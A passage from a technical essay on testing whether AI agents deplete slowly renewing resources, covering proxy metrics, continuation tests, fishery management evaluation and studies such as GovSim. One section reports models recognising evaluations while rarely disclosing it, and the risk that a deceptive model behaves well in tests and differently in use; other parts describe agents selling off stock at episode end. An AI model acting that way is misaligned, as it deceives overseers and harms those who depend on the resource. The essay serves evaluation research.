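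Evidence from ordinary monitoring is weaker. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested many such indicators on plankton records from lakes and found them of limited use. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings had earlier pointed out a selection effect, in which researchers who search only records of systems that collapsed will find apparent warnings that arose by chance.

In a slow stock, the signs may also become detectable too late to help. If a fleet in the example fishery takes a fixed 0.94 fish a year, the stock settles at 75. At 1.20 a year it settles at 60, and any catch above 1.25 eventually reduces it to zero. As the catch rises from 0.94 to 1.20, the correlation between one year's deviation and the next year's rises from 0.975 to 0.990. Thirty years of perfect surveys would estimate that correlation only to within about 0.04, which is too imprecise to detect the rise. A stock that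 declines steadily without a tipping point may give no such warning. These indicators are better suited to fast systems with frequent readings, and even there they should supplement a measured floor.

### Choosing and checking a proxy

1. Name the later outcome that the stock is supposed to produce, and the date by which it should appear. For a shop, this could be repeat orders over the next year. For a codebase, it could be the time that later changes take, since a code-quality score is only another surrogate.
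2. List the ways in which the agent could raise its score by using up the stock, and check that the proxy would fall in each case. If the agent can refuse refunds, track repeat orders from customers who complained.
3. Start with the short-run value of the outcome itself. Add other signals only if they improve predictions for experiments that the developer did not use to fit the proxy. Cunningham and colleagues report that actions which take effort, such as a long comment or a bookmark, tend to predict retention better than quick ones. Surveys of random users help too, but one platform's predictions of individual answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones.
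4. Run at least one long experiment with fixed groups, and include a policy that uses up the stock faster than anyone intends to, within limits that the users or the stock can bear. Estimate the half-life from it. After four half-lives, about 94% of the effect has appeared.
5. Compare the decisions that the proxy would have led to with those that the long-run result supports. Count the harmful changes it would have approved separately from the good ones it would have missed. Repeat this for each group of users, because, as *PROXIMA* (2026) explains, a proxy that works well on average can give the wrong signal for some of them.
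6. Keep a small group permanently on a fixed policy after launch. From time to time, give it and the agent's own users the same treatment for a while and compare how they respond.
7. Hold back at least one reading that the agent can neither see nor earn reward from, such as an outside survey. If the proxy rises while that reading falls, stop training and find out why.
8. Validate the proxy again whenever the agent gains a new kind of action or a much stronger model replaces it. The old experiments covered only what earlier versions could do.

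## Designing a test that sees past the end of the episode

A surrogate predicts later losses from early signs. When an agent works in a simulator, a tester can measure those losses directly by letting the simulation continue after scoring stops. The procedure has five steps and needs no retraining.

### Record the stock beside the score

The tester first records how much of each known stock is left at the end of the episode, in its own unit, such as fish or metres of water. In the worked example, this separates the agent that scores 56.25 and leaves no fish from the one that scores 6.25 and leaves 50. The tester should also record each stock's lowest level during the episode, because an agent can run a stock dangerously low and let it recover before the last day.

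We can spot an obvious sell-off from these figures, but we can't tell whether the remaining stock is enough. The agent that takes 2 fish a year leaves 46.2 after five years, which looks much like 50. An agent that leaves 30 may have done damage or made the best possible choice. Any stock that nobody thought of is also missing from the record.

### Hand the final state to a fixed policy

A continuation test puts a value on the difference. The tester saves the state in which the agent's episode ends, hands it to a reference policy that never changes, and adds up what that policy earns from there. The tester then does the same with the final state of a baseline agent, one that treats the stock acceptably. The reference policy's expected earnings from state s are

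J(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

and the loss is

L = J(s_baseline) − J(s_agent)

The agent's net contribution is its extra income compared with the baseline agent, minus L, with both valued on the last day of the episode.

For the fishery at a 2% discount rate, a suitable reference policy sells any fish above 30, lets a smaller stock recover to 30, and then harvests the regrowth. Its earnings J(x) equal the continuation value V(x). The baseline agent takes 1.25 fish a year and leaves 50 fish, worth 72.5. An agent that does the same but sells all 50 on the last day gains 50 and loses 72.5 of future value, so its net contribution is −22.5. The table compares four agents with the baseline, with 2% interest added to income earned before the last day.

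| What the agent does | Stock left | Extra income | Loss L | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 2 a year | 46.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 | +0.2 |
| Sells 20 on the first day, then holds 30 | 30 | 21.1 | 20 | +1.1 |
| Takes 1.25 a year, then sells everything | 0 | 50 | 72.5 | −22.5 |
| Sells everything on the first day | 0 | 48.7 | 72.5 | −23.8 |

The agent that sells down to 30 does better overall, so the test does not penalise depletion whose benefits outweigh its losses. If nobody will use the stock after the episode, J is zero for every final state, L is also zero, and selling off the stock is correct.

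The agent that takes 2 a year also passes, although it would eventually empty the sea. The reference policy takes over after five years and stops the overfishing before it does any harm. A continuation test measures the damage an agent has already done, so it misses the damage the agent would do if it carried on.

A sell-off can also pass the test if the continuation is too short. With 50 fish, the reference policy earns 20 at once and then 1.05 a year. After ten years it has earned 29.5 in present value, less than the 50 from the sell-off. The continuation must run for 42 years before the measured loss exceeds 50. If that is impractical, the tester can stop earlier and add an estimated value for the fish still in the water.

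The reference policy must also make good use of the stock. A policy that takes half a fish a year earns 25 whether the stock starts at 50 or 15, so a test based on it would show no loss when the stock falls from 50 to 15, though the true loss is about 36. A policy that sells everything at once earns exactly 50 from 50 fish, so selling off the stock appears to lose nothing. The agent may behave this way itself, so the tester shouldn't use a copy of it as the reference. Repeating the test with two or three different competent policies shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference.

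The factory simulator built by Wodecki and colleagues supports this kind of test because it can branch a completed run at any period and continue it under different decisions, with the same random events. In one example, they branched a run to delay the assembly of four monitors by one period. The final cash balance fell by 208, but 200 of this was a customer's payment that would arrive just after the run ended, and only the remaining 8, a late-delivery penalty, was a real loss. A tester should therefore count money owed or extend the continuation until the payment arrives.

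The simulator restores the factory but not the agent's memory, so the tester has to decide what the successor inherits. An agent's notes may record which supplier is unreliable, and losing them costs money even if the warehouse is full. To measure the stock alone, the tester can start both continuations with the same notes. Wodecki and colleagues warn that their strongest reference, which knows future events, is not proven to be optimal, so L measures what one policy could have earned, which may be less than the most possible.

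### Change the length of the episode

To find out what the agent would do if it carried on, the tester runs it in longer episodes and compares the stock on the same date in the longer and shorter episodes.

| What the agent does | Stock after year 5 of a 5-year episode | Of a 10-year episode | Of a 20-year episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 1.25 a year, sells everything at the end | 0 | 50 | 50 |
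| Sells everything on the first day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes 2 a year | 46.2 | 46.2 | 46.2 |

Only the agent that sells at the end changes its behavior when the length of the run changes. Longer runs also make the steady overuse easier to see, since the agent that takes 2 a year has 42 fish left after ten years and 34 after twenty.

The tester should run each episode length twice, telling the agent the end date in one run and hiding it in the other. If the agent spares the stock only when it doesn't know the date, it may well sell off the stock before the end of a real contract. A quicker variant is to tell the agent that the episode lasts 20 years and stop it after five. An agent that sells only near the end will leave the fish alone during those five years.

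Hiding the date from an agent does not always stop it from anticipating the end of an episode. An agent trained only on five-year episodes may have learned to sell in year five regardless of the date it is shown, and a language model may guess that a simulation will stop after a round number of steps. Test episodes of irregular length, including some longer than any in training, make such guesses less useful.

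### Find the discount rate that fits the path

A planner benchmark is the best path that a single well-informed decision maker could achieve in the same simulator. It shows whether anyone could have preserved the stock. If a planner using the official discount rate also empties the stock, the fact that the agent emptied it is not evidence of a fault.

The tester can then calculate the planner's path at several discount rates and see which comes closest to the agent's. For the fishery without harvest costs, this only requires turning the target formula round:

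δ = r(1 − x/50)

where x is the level at which the agent holds the stock. An agent that settles at 20 fish behaves like an owner with a discount rate of 3%, when the ministry chose 2%. An agent that leaves no fish behaves like an owner with a rate of at least 5%, but the formula can't show how much higher.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) applied this method to groups of language-model agents that shared an energy reserve. The depletion resembled what self-interested users would choose with a discount factor of about 0.90 to 0.92 per round. At 0.95, such users would have maintained the reserve. The researchers point out that this comparison doesn't measure a discount factor inside the models, because poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could produce the same pattern of depletion.

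In the fishery, an owner who discounts at 2% but believes that the fish grow at 3% a year will keep about 17 fish. A tester who knows that the true growth rate is 5% would infer a discount rate of 3.3%, and might try to make the agent more patient instead of correcting its belief about growth. The inferred rate also depends on harvest costs. If an agent keeps 29 fish, the tester would infer a rate of 2.1% if fishing costs nothing, but 4% if each fish costs 10/x to catch, where x is the number of fish in the stock. If several users share the stock, the benchmark needs the same number of users, or the tester will mistake the effects of sharing for impatience.

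Sometimes no constant rate fits the agent's behavior. A planner in this fishery would move to its target as fast as possible and then stay there, while the agent that takes 2 a year does neither. The poor fit suggests that the agent isn't responding to the stock at all, and the tester should check whether the agent can see the stock level.

### Include a plentiful stock and count what goes unused

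An agent may spare a scarce stock only because it rarely does anything, or deplete one because its instructions push it to take too much. The tester can check for both by adding a condition in which the stock regrows faster than the agents need to use it. A good agent takes what it needs in this condition, and the stock stays healthy. If the stock still runs down, the tester should look for a fault in the instructions or the available actions before blaming scarcity.

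Under-use is easy to overlook because it leaves a large stock. An agent that never fishes has 56 fish after five years, and its net contribution in the continuation test is only −0.4 because the next owner can still sell the extra fish. After 50 years the agent has 92 fish, but its net contribution is −65. Under-use can therefore be detected with long runs or by comparing the agent's income with the planner's.

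Two averages over the T recorded dates keep the errors apart:

over-use = (1/T) Σ max(0, x* − xₜ)/x*

under-use = (1/T) Σ max(0, xₜ − x*)/x*

where x* is the target and xₜ the stock at date t. An agent that holds 15 fish half the time and 45 the other half has an average stock of exactly 30, but it scores 0.25 on both measures. When the best plan is to fish in pulses, as in the halibut model, x* should follow the planner's path instead of staying fixed.

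*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) presents small grid environments that illustrate both approaches to scoring. In the sustainability task, food regrows more slowly as it becomes scarce and never returns once it is gone, but the score counts only food eaten. Depletion lowers that score only if the run lasts long enough for the agent to go hungry. Other tasks penalise both too little and too much food in the agent's body. A tester could similarly penalise the agent when a stock is too low or too high.

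### Test against many versions of the stock

All five steps depend on the simulator, and nobody knows exactly how a wild fish population grows. Fisheries scientists deal with this through management strategy evaluation, which tests a harvest rule in many simulated fisheries. They first build operating models, which ICCAT's *Specifications for MSE Trials for Atlantic Tropical Tunas* describes as alternative hypotheses about how the fishery has behaved. In each model, the computer generates the imperfect data that real surveys would collect, the harvest rule sets a catch from those data alone, and the simulated fleet takes it. This cycle repeats over simulated decades. The scientists then compare rules by how often each one meets the managers' objectives. *Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) says the main difficulties include stating those objectives, describing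 the uncertainty and deciding how plausible each trial is.

Southern bluefin tuna is a well-documented case. The countries that fish for it set catch limits through the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna. They could not agree on the state of the stock or how to assess it, so they agreed on a set of rival models and looked for a catch-limit rule that worked across them. They adopted one in 2011. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) calls it the first comprehensively tested rule for an internationally managed tuna stock.

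A 2019 replacement uses three kinds of data: catch rates from longline boats, DNA-based estimates of the number of two-year-old fish, and counts of closely related fish, which indicate how many adults there are. The part based on two-year-olds leaves the catch limit unchanged when their recent average is between 1 and 2.6 million. It multiplies the limit by 0.35 when the average is half a million, but by only 1.19 when it is 5.2 million, so it cuts the limit much more sharply than it raises it. The limit can change by at most 3,000 tonnes at a time.

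Hillary, Preece and Davies (2019), in *Performance of a revised candidate MP using all 3 input data sources*, tested this rule before its adoption. They adjusted it so that, in the main set of models, the stock had a 50% chance of reaching 30% of its unfished level by 2035. They measured the stock by total reproductive output, which gives more weight to fish that contribute more offspring. They then tested the adjusted rule under less favourable assumptions.

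| Assumption | Median stock in 2035, as a share of the unfished level |
|---|---|
| Main set of models | 30% (by design) |
| One high survey result from 2016 left out | 28% |
| Boats 25% better at finding fish since 2008 | 27% |
| Half as many young fish for five years | 24% |
| Half as many young fish, and the survey result left out | 21% |

The worst results came from a model that based its estimates only on the areas where boats had fished. In that model the stock started below 10% and missed every target, but it still almost tripled by 2050 under the rule. Testing the rule on a single "best" model would not have shown this range of results.

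The simulations also revealed a flaw in an earlier version, which tended to raise the catch limit twice and then cut it. That version followed the trend in catch rates, which rose and fell as a few unusually large generations of fish passed through the fishery. Hillary and colleagues replaced the trend with fixed thresholds, and the probability of this pattern fell to 2%.

Choosing the target was a separate decision. CCSBT's *Report of the 24th Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (2019) estimates from the simulations that a more cautious target, 35% by 2040, would have reduced the total catch up to 2035 by 30,000 to 36,000 tonnes and made the stock about two percentage points larger. The committee kept the 30% target. It compared four candidate rules and recommended the one that was best, or equal best, on six of seven criteria.

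The real stock has since recovered faster than planned. CCSBT (2025) reports that it was at 10% of its initial level in 2009 and 20% in the 2020 assessment. The 2026 assessment put it at 28%, with a range of 21% to 37%, and CCSBT now expects it to reach the target by 2028. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the recovery is due to the new rule. There was no second tuna stock without a rule to compare it with, the earlier rule governed catches until 2020, and fleets caught less than the limit every year from 2017 to 2024.

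After adopting a rule, the scientists keep testing the models by checking each year whether new data fall within the range that 95% of the simulations produced. Takahashi and Itoh (2025), in *A Check of Operating Model Predictions from the Viewpoint of Implementation*, found the 2024 catch rate only just inside that range. The 2025 figure was so high that the committee declared "exceptional circumstances". According to CCSBT, the committee judged the risk to the stock low and kept the planned limit. An agent's developer can do the same by storing the range of stock levels from the tests and reviewing the agent whenever the real stock leaves that range. Stock levels above the range should also trigger a review, because they too mean that the simulator is wrong about something.

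### Wrong growth, missing thresholds and rare collapses

A small error in a simulator's regrowth rate can make a destructive policy look safe. Suppose an agent keeps a stock at 30 fish by taking a fixed 1.05 a year. In a simulator with 5% growth, it can do this forever. If the real growth rate is 4%, the stock runs out after about 65 years, and longer simulations or more runs at 5% would not reveal this. A tester can run the agent at 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%. An agent that catches only the fish above 30 would keep the stock safe at all four rates.

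The continuation test is too lenient if its growth curve leaves out a threshold below which the population dies out. With the ordinary growth curve, 15 fish are worth 36.8 because they can recover. If the real population dies out below 20, those fish are worth only 15, which is what the next owner could get by selling them at once. When biologists suspect a threshold but can't locate it, the rival models should include several possible values for it.

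Detecting rare collapses takes many runs. If an agent empties the stock in one run out of twenty on average, 20 runs have a 36% chance of showing no collapse. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Ordinary results can also vary widely between runs. Wodecki and colleagues ran the same team of language-model agents twice in the same simulated factory, and it made a profit of about 204,000 in one run and lost about 8,000 in the other.

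Using the same random events for both continuations reduces the noise in L. If the two earnings are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.9, the tester needs a tenth as many runs for the same precision. This helps with averages but much less with rare disasters. To find these, the tester can start some runs with the stock near a dangerously low level or impose several bad years in a row, as the tuna scientists did when they halved the number of young fish. The tester should report the worst runs as well as the average.

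### When the agent recognises the test

An agent's behaviour in a test is useful evidence only if the agent behaves similarly in use, and language models have become good at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. A tester therefore can't assume that a model takes a simulated fishery for a real one.

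Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently once in use. Such a model could spare the fish in a test and sell them afterwards. A test could also make a model look worse than it is, if the model empties a simulated sea because it concludes that no real fish are at stake. The figures on test recognition do not show how often either happens.

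A partial check is to put the same equations into different settings. The stock could be fish in one version, customer goodwill in another and shared computing time in a third, with some versions written like a benchmark and others built from records of real work. If the amount the agent leaves changes with the wording, no single version reliably predicts its behaviour in use. A constant amount is more reassuring, but the model may have recognised every version as a test. Searching its written reasoning for mentions of a test isn't enough either, because Opus 4.6 rarely disclosed what it had recognised.

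The developer therefore has to keep measuring the real stock after releasing the agent, using readings that the agent cannot influence. A difference from the simulations may take years to show in a slow stock, so an agent should at first control only a small part of the stock, such as one fishing ground or a few wells.

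## What reinforcement-learning agents did in simulated fisheries, farms and infrastructure

The agents in this section worked only in simulators. Their results still show whether trial and error can find a policy that sustains a stock, and which settings prevent that.

### One manager, one fishery

The easiest test is a fishery whose best policy is already known. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained a neural network to set yearly quotas for a simulated stock with random growth. The best policy there is constant escapement, which leaves the same number of fish in the water every year and takes the rest. Over 100 runs of 100 years, the agent's total catch was indistinguishable from that of the best policy. The agent left slightly more fish than necessary and set its quotas too low when the stock was very large, though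 the stock was rarely that large in the simulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares seven methods with an exact optimum in a similar test.

*Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) examines fisheries that are too complicated to solve exactly. In the hardest one, the fleet catches two species, a third preys on both, and the growth rate of one of the harvested species halves over the first 100 years. An episode lasts 200 years and the reward is the catch. If any species falls below 0.05 (its natural range is 0.5 to 1), the episode ends and the agent loses 100/t points, where t is the year.

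They compared the agent with the best constant-escapement rule and the best constant-mortality rule, which takes the same fraction of the stock every year. With a single species, the agent rediscovered constant escapement. When one of three species was harvested, all the methods did about equally well. When two of the three were harvested, the agent earned more than either rule and caused fewer collapses. Constant mortality with a low enough fraction could also avoid collapses, but it gave up a considerable part of the catch.

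Most of the collapses were of the predator, which nobody was fishing. The fixed rules respond only to the species being harvested, while the agent learned to cut both catches when predators became scarce. The collapse penalty gave it an incentive to do this because it covered all three species, and a reward that counted only the catch would have given it much less incentive.

In the single-species fishery, the agent also learned a bad habit from the collapse rule. It stopped fishing when the stock was somewhat too low, as it should, but fished hard again when hardly any fish were left. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think it learned this early in training, when collapses were common and catching the last fish before the episode ended earned more than leaving them. Collapses soon became rare, so the agent collected no new data that could correct the habit. Developers who end episodes at near-extinction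 can expect the same behaviour, which is another reason to start some episodes with very few fish and let those episodes continue.

The score gives no credit for fish left after year 200, but this probably did little harm. The agent sees only the populations, so it can't tell the last year from any other. A sell-off would also be worth little. With logistic growth, a stock of K/2 yields rK/4 a year, so selling all of it brings in as much as

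(K/2) / (rK/4) = 2/r

years of the maximum sustainable yield. The growth rate here is 1, so a sell-off is worth about two years of harvests in an episode of 200, if we ignore the predator. In the worked example, with a growth rate of 5%, it is worth 40 years of harvests in an episode of five.

Discounting hardly mattered either. The agent trained with the default settings of a standard software library, where γ is 0.99. With yearly steps, that is a discount rate of about 1% a year, which lowers the target for a single logistic stock from 0.5 to 0.495. The results are good evidence that trained agents can handle several interacting species, but they provide almost no evidence about slow stocks.

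### How long the score has to run

A second experiment by Lapeyrolerie and colleagues shows how much the length of the evaluation can matter. The agent manages an ecosystem whose environment slowly deteriorates towards a tipping point. Each year the agent earns a benefit proportional to the state of the ecosystem and pays a conservation cost that rises with the square of its effort. The comparison policy spends just enough to offset the deterioration.

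The agent spent much more than the comparison policy at first and fell well behind. It overtook that policy after about 200 steps and finished the 500-step run clearly ahead, because random shocks had pushed more and more of the other policy's ecosystems over the tipping point. An evaluation that stopped after 100 steps would have ranked the wrong policy higher. The agent abandoned 3 of its 100 ecosystems, where the damage was so severe that rescue no longer seemed worth the cost.

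Very long episodes are also sometimes necessary to include rare events. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, studied walleye, a freshwater fish, in a model of lakes in Alberta. In most years the number of young fish varies moderately, but in about one year in 40 it is 10 to 30 times the usual level. A 20-year episode has a 60% chance of containing no such year, so they used episodes of 1,000 years, which contain about 25. Longer episodes also make a final sell-off a smaller share of the score. In the worked example, it would make up 4% of the score over 1,000 years, compared with 89% over five.

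The manager in this model never sees the true stock. A survey estimates the total weight of the fish with a standard error of 10%. The same weight can mean many small fish or a few large ones, so the researchers also gave some agents the average weight of a fish. This helped when the score counted only large, trophy-sized fish, but not when the score was the total catch or favoured steady catches by raising each year's catch to the power 0.6. The value of a second measurement thus depends on the score as well as on the biology. Numerical optimisation also did considerably better than standard rules based on reference points.

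Barfuss and Mann's learner sometimes gained about 1% from a coarser view of the stock. They trained it with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a stock growth rate of 0.8 per step. Discounting could reduce the learner's earnings by more than the coarser view raised them. In the smallest version of the environment, the policy with the best long-run average earned 25% more than the learner with an exact view. In the larger versions, it earned 1% to 2% more. The simulation has no episodes and therefore no final sell-off, but it prevents the stock from disappearing completely, so the learner never faces an irreversible loss.

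### Agents that share a stock

In the apple game of Perolat and colleagues (2017), now mainly of historical interest, a group of agents stripped the map of apples. It is still a clear case of depletion that impatience does not explain. The agents had a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 per step. In a dense patch, a picked apple has a 10% chance of growing back at each step, so its replacement keeps about 91% of its value after discounting. In a patch with only one or two apples left, the chance is 1% and the replacement keeps about 50%. An agent alone on the map would therefore gain by keeping patches dense.

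In one simulation, twelve agents harvested apples and could fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. At first they ignored the beam and harvested faster and faster, and from about the 900th episode they emptied the map every time. Around the 1,500th episode, they began using the beam on one another. With fewer agents harvesting at once, the apples lasted, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents kept depleting the apples. In another run, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent defended a territory and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map.

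Perolat and colleagues measured sustainability by the average time at which agents collected their apples. This measure detects early depletion, but a sell-off on the last step would raise it. In the worked example, the average collection time is year 3.0 for the agent that takes 1.25 fish a year and year 4.8 for the agent that does the same and then sells everything, so the second agent would appear more sustainable.

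Fighting over territory is a wasteful way to protect a stock, and newer work tries to change how the agents learn. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, start from the question of which action each agent would want everyone to take. Their agents learn only from steps on which all of them happened to choose the same action a:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of everyone taking action a in state s, α is the learning rate, r is the agent's own reward, and the maximum is over the next shared action a′. The agent never learns what it could gain by taking more than the others. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all the agents arrive at the same estimates, which lead to the best policy they could all share.

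They tested the method on GovSim's fishing scenario. Five ordinary learners, each treating the others as part of the environment, emptied the lake in the first month. Under the best shared policy, the fish lasted all 12 months, and the method learned such policies with up to 200 agents. Large groups need a common source of random numbers to explore together, because even five agents picking independently at random among ten actions would all agree only once in 10,000 steps on average.

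The proof covers only games in which every agent has the same options and rewards, and the method does not protect against an agent that departs from the shared policy. Lasting 12 months is also a weak test of whether the lake is safe, because the best shared policy may still empty it in the last month.

### Prices set by a trained policymaker

In *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (2021), Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues left the harvesters selfish and trained another agent, the policymaker, to set the prices they receive. Eight harvesters fish four stocks. Each sees the last prices and its own effort and income, but not the stocks. The policymaker sees the stocks, and its reward combines the harvesters' income, the buyers' benefit, fairness, and a penalty that grows as the most depleted stock falls below its unfished level. All the agents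 have a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. An episode lasts up to 500 steps but ends early if any stock runs out, and the agents get no extra reward for fish that remain at the end.

The table compares the policymaker with ordinary market prices, at which supply equals demand. The shortfall is the average distance below the unfished level.

| Who sets the prices | Shortfall, normal stocks | Shortfall, scarce stocks | Scarce-stock episodes that end in depletion |
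|---|---|---|---|
| The market | 34% | 97.3% | 9.8% |
| Policymaker with all four goals | 28.5% | 82.1% | 4.6% |
| Policymaker that values only the stocks | 26% | 63.3% | 2.2% |

A shortfall of zero would mean no fishing. With this growth curve, the largest sustainable harvest keeps each stock about 24% below its unfished level. The policymaker came close to that shortfall when stocks were normal, but when they were scarce, even its best version left them badly depleted.

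The policymaker with all four goals reduced harvesters' income and buyers' benefit by about 7% each. It also set prices 170% to 437% above market prices, and about 14% of the catch went unsold. Danassis and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from market prices, which reduced the difference to between 17% and 20%. They report that the penalty did not significantly affect the original goals. But the shortfall rose from 28.7% to 33.6%, almost the same as under market prices, so nearly all the protection was lost.

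The paper also contains a theorem about a single harvester with a fixed end date, whose costs are the same however hard it fishes. It gives a condition under which fishing at full effort is the best choice:

bₜ / (highest later b) > (1/2S) × Σ (γe^g)^j, summed from j = 1 to T − t

Here bₜ is the buyers' total budget in month t, which sets the price, S is the unfished stock, g is the growth rate and T is the last month. The right-hand side has one term for each month left, so it shrinks as the end approaches. In the paper's example, with γ = 0.9 and g = 0.105 a month, the current budget must be 47.5 times any later one when five years remain, 9.5 times when one year remains and 0.8 times when one month remains. A harvester needs less incentive to take the maximum near the end because it has fewer future harvests to lose and the model gives the final stock no value.

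The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, the monthly discount rate and growth rate are both 10.5%, or about 126% a year, so the rule F′(x) = δ gives a target stock of zero. Full effort is the best choice from the first month even if the price never changes, and it cuts the stock to less than a thousandth of its unfished level within five months. The discount factor explains this depletion more than the market prices do. The result about the last months is also only theoretical, since Danassis and colleagues did not report whether their trained harvesters fished harder as the end approached.

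### Farms

Soil changes much more slowly than the fish in these simulators, but most crop simulators used for reinforcement learning had covered only a single season. In 2022, Matteo Turchetta and colleagues released CyclesGym for longer-term decisions. It uses the Cycles crop model, which carries soil conditions over from year to year and can simulate crop rotations. In case studies, they trained agents to apply nitrogen and choose crops over several years. WOFOSTGym, which William Solow and colleagues released in 2025, covers 23 annual crops and two perennial ones. Agents managing perennials have to plan further ahead because the same plants must bear fruit in later years.

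These tools make it possible to train an agent on soil it has depleted itself. But no published study appears to have changed only the length of the training horizon and compared the resulting soil. If a multi-year agent can rotate crops and a one-season agent can't, any difference in the soil may be due to the rotation rather than the longer horizon.

Training episodes of a few years may also be too short. In the constrained nitrogen study, the agent whose reward included the soil indicators removed roughly 15 kg of nitrogen per hectare in a typical season. If a field holds 5,000 kg per hectare, that is a loss of 1.5% over five years and 12% over forty. In five-year training episodes, the loss would have almost no effect on yields.

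A clean experiment would train otherwise identical agents on episodes of 1, 5 or 20 years, with the same actions, yearly discount rate and total number of simulated years of training. Each agent would then farm the same field for 40 years without a reset, and the researchers would compare soil nitrogen as well as profit. CyclesGym already has most of what this experiment requires.

### Bridges and wind farms

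The condition of a structure is a stock that only repairs can restore. In 2023, Pascal Leroy, Pablo Morato and colleagues released IMP-MARL, a set of simulated maintenance problems that includes offshore wind farms and supports up to 100 agents. Each agent looks after one component and decides every year whether to inspect it, repair it or do nothing. Together the agents try to minimise the cost of inspections and repairs plus the expected cost of failures over 20 or 30 years. In most of the problems, agents that trained together but acted separately did better than rules written by experts.

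A fixed planning period gives such agents a reason to put off repairs near its end. Suppose a repair costs 20 and lowers the expected cost of failures by 4 a year. Without discounting, it pays for itself only if more than five years remain. If five components a year start to need this repair, the agents leave 20 of them unrepaired over the last four years. This saves 400 on repairs and adds 200 to the expected cost of failures, so the agents' score improves by 200, but the next manager inherits a repair bill of 400.

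This is the right decision if the owner will dismantle the wind farm at the end of the period, but for a bridge that stays in use, it is the same mistake as the last-day sale of fish. It can also distort a comparison with expert rules, which typically inspect at fixed intervals and repair the damage they find, right up to the last year. Part of a trained agent's advantage may then come from repairs it has left undone. Researchers could check this by reporting repairs year by year and by adding the cost of any damage that remains at the end to the totals for both policies.

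### After the last step

Perolat and colleagues, Danassis and colleagues, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, and Montealegre-Mora and colleagues (2023) trained agents in episodes of fixed maximum length, using simulated fish, apples or ecosystems that could collapse. None of the four studies checked what the final stock could still supply after the episode. Some measured stocks during the episode, which catches early depletion but can miss depletion near the end.

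The omission matters less for most of these environments than it would for a slow stock, as the table shows by comparing three of them with the worked example. The last column gives the number of steps of harvesting at the largest sustainable level that would equal the value of selling off the entire stock.

| Environment | Episode | γ per step | Growth rate per step | Value of a sell-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
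| Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, 2023, one logistic species | 200 years | 0.99 | 1 | 2 |
| Danassis and colleagues | up to 500 steps | 0.99 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Barfuss and Mann | none | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Worked example | 5 years | 1 | 0.05 | 40 |

In the first three simulations, a depleted stock hurts the agent within a few steps, while it is still earning rewards. The agents' success there doesn't show how they would manage an aquifer or a field, where the loss comes decades later. Researchers could test this quickly by lowering the growth rate in the same simulators and retraining the agents. Those in the 2023 fishery paper took at most an hour to train.

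A simulator also can't show whether a policy would still work if the simulator were wrong. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues randomly varied the parameters of their hardest fishery, with a standard deviation of up to 20%, and trained a new agent for each variation. The agents kept their advantage over constant escapement. This shows that the training method works for many similar fisheries, but not that an agent trained on one of them could safely manage another.

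Records of real stocks help only a little. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues applied their quota-setting agent to data on Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell sharply. The agent's quotas were lower than the actual catch every year, and it would eventually have closed the fishery. As they acknowledge, nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered. Constant escapement, which needs no neural network, would also have closed the fishery once the stock fell below the policy's target.

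The Alberta walleye fishery would suit a real trial. Managers already set a separate catch limit for each of about 30 lakes, based on a yearly netting survey. They could randomly assign some lakes to a trained policy and keep the rest under the present rules, with a minimum stock level in both groups. Walleye in the model mature at about six years, so the trial would need a decade or more to show whether the fish were replacing themselves.

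## What language-model agents did with shared resources

The agents in the simulated fisheries and farms learned from reward how their stock behaved. A language-model agent starts with a written description of the stock and an instruction, and chooses each harvest by generating text. How far ahead it plans depends on its general training, the wording of the prompt and how long it reasons before answering, rather than on a preset discount factor.

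### GovSim

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim in 2024, and much of the later research copies its design. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 units. The game lasts 12 rounds, or ends early if fewer than 5 units remain. Two other scenarios use the same numbers for a pasture and a polluted river.

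The group can take half of a full lake in every round, which is 50 units, or 10 per agent. A group that empties the lake at once harvests 100 units, while one that takes 50 in each of the first 11 rounds and everything in the last harvests 650. Even agents that care only about these 12 rounds therefore have good reason to hold back.

Piatti and colleagues tested groups of agents using 15 models, and most groups failed to sustain the shared resource. Even the best model kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups whose agents could talk to each other overused it less. Agents also did better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did.

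The lake in GovSim recovers very quickly. Emptying it yields only as much as two rounds of sustainable harvests, whereas emptying the stock in the worked example yields as much as 40 years of them. GovSim therefore tests whether agents can divide a known quantity and leave enough behind, but it provides little evidence about how they handle losses that take decades to appear.

### The right calculation for one agent

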